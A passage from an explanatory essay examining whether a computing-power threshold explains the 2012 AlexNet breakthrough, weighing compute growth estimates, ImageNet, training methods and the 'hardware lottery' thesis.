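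A threshold may also appear in one measure and not in another, as it did with aeroplanes. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) examined 38 trends in technology, chosen because they seemed likely to contain jumps, and found that 20 of them had jumped more than ten years ahead of trend. Aircraft speed records from 1903 to 1976 contain only one such jump, of 19 years. But the first aeroplane to cross the Atlantic non-stop, in 1919, put the speed of delivering a military payload across the ocean about 350 years ahead of its trend. An aeroplane that can fly only three-quarters of the way is useless for that purpose, however steadily its range has improved. The contest measured mistakes, and their number would be expected to change more smoothly than the number of products good enough to sell.

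The size of neural networks did not jump in 2012 either. Parameter counts for 139 machine learning systems from 1952 to 2021 show no break in the trend that year, though language models grew suddenly between 2016 and 2018. AlexNet was far larger than LeCun's 1998 network, but researchers had already built networks of intermediate size, including some with 12 million weights in 2010.

Graphics cards could also make a gradual threshold look abrupt. In the 50-step model, a 40-fold increase in compute raises the success rate from 8% to 44%. Researchers who bought a graphics card could get that much more compute in a day instead of waiting about nine years.

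### Computing power before and after the breakthrough

At least one researcher had named a threshold in advance. In 1987 Terrence Sejnowski, one of NETtalk's creators, estimated that simulating the brain would take 10^15 operations a second, about 100,000 times what the largest general-purpose computer could do. He noted that the cost of computing had fallen tenfold every five years and calculated that $3 million would buy this much power by about 2015. AlexNet's success three years before that date does not confirm his threshold, because his forecast was about matching a whole brain, while AlexNet only labelled photographs and ran on two gaming graphics cards.

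Training compute began to grow much faster at about the time of the breakthrough. Epoch AI, updating the series by Sevilla and colleagues, estimated that the compute used to train notable systems grew 4.1-fold a year from 2010 to May 2024 (90% interval 3.7 to 4.6), doubling about every six months. For the ten largest systems at any time, growth averaged 5.3-fold a year over the whole period but slowed to about 4.2-fold after 2018.

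Hardware could not have improved that fast. Growth of 4.1-fold a year comes to about 380 million-fold over 14 years. If the price of computing had halved every two years, the same money would have bought only 128 times as much by the end. Developers must have got most of the remaining three-million-fold increase by spending more, training for longer and using chips better suited to the work. This fits the view that success attracted money, which then paid for more compute.

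But money cannot explain the breakthrough itself. Hinton's group had trained a speech-recognition network with CUDA in 2009, and Hinton told a thousand researchers at a conference to buy Nvidia's cards. When he asked Nvidia for a free one, it refused. Google paid $44 million for the group's company only after AlexNet had won.

The timing also counts against AlexNet as the start of the faster growth. Sevilla and colleagues place the change between 2010 and 2012 and think 2010 fits the evidence best. Epoch AI tentatively suggests that researchers had been running experiments that were small for the available hardware, then found that larger networks worked better and quickly scaled up to use it. If so, computers were fast enough some time before 2012, and the date of the breakthrough depended partly on when researchers tried larger networks.

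### Data, training methods and the hardware lottery

ImageNet is the strongest rival explanation. LeCun could not have trained AlexNet in the early 1990s even on a fast enough computer, because nobody had collected enough labelled photographs. But the images were not enough on their own, since every team had them in 2010 and 2011 and still mislabelled at least a quarter of the test images. In 2012 AlexNet's rivals had the same images and could have bought the same graphics cards, but their error rates were still at least 25%. AlexNet's lead that year therefore came from its method, which needed both the images and the cards to work so well.

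Cheap computing contributed to the breakthrough through the internet as well as through graphics cards. Li's group found its images with an internet search engine and paid people around the world to label them on their own computers, neither of which would have been practical in 1990.

Training methods had improved too. AlexNet used simpler artificial neurons and randomly switched off some signals during training. Karpathy got useful gains by adding both changes to the 1989 digit reader, but the gains were much too small to make up for a lack of computing power. Cireşan and colleagues had set their record with plain back-propagation and an older type of neuron, so the newer methods were not essential for every task.

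The computer scientist Sara Hooker offers a different explanation, the "hardware lottery", in which a research idea wins because it happens to suit the available machines and not because it is better than the alternatives. Neural networks fit this description well. When Nvidia developed CUDA, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had scientific work such as weather simulation in mind rather than AI specifically. Gamers had already created a large market for Nvidia's graphics chips, and the makers of Lisp machines never had a market of that size. In the 1960s, by contrast, digital computers suited programs that manipulated symbols better than they suited neural networks.

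The hardware lottery helps explain why neural networks led the recovery, but it is hard to test because nobody knows how well other methods would have done if engineers had spent decades building chips for them. The method itself also mattered more in 2012 than this explanation implies, because anyone could buy a graphics card and AlexNet's rivals still lost badly.

The evidence suggests that limited computing power held neural networks back between the late 1980s and about 2010, but not that they failed completely below some threshold. They could already read cheques in the 1990s, and they improved as they grew. With graphics cards and enough photographs to train on, they beat support vector machines at recognising ordinary objects. That made them worth using even for researchers who had dismissed them, and gave companies a reason to pay for much larger ones.
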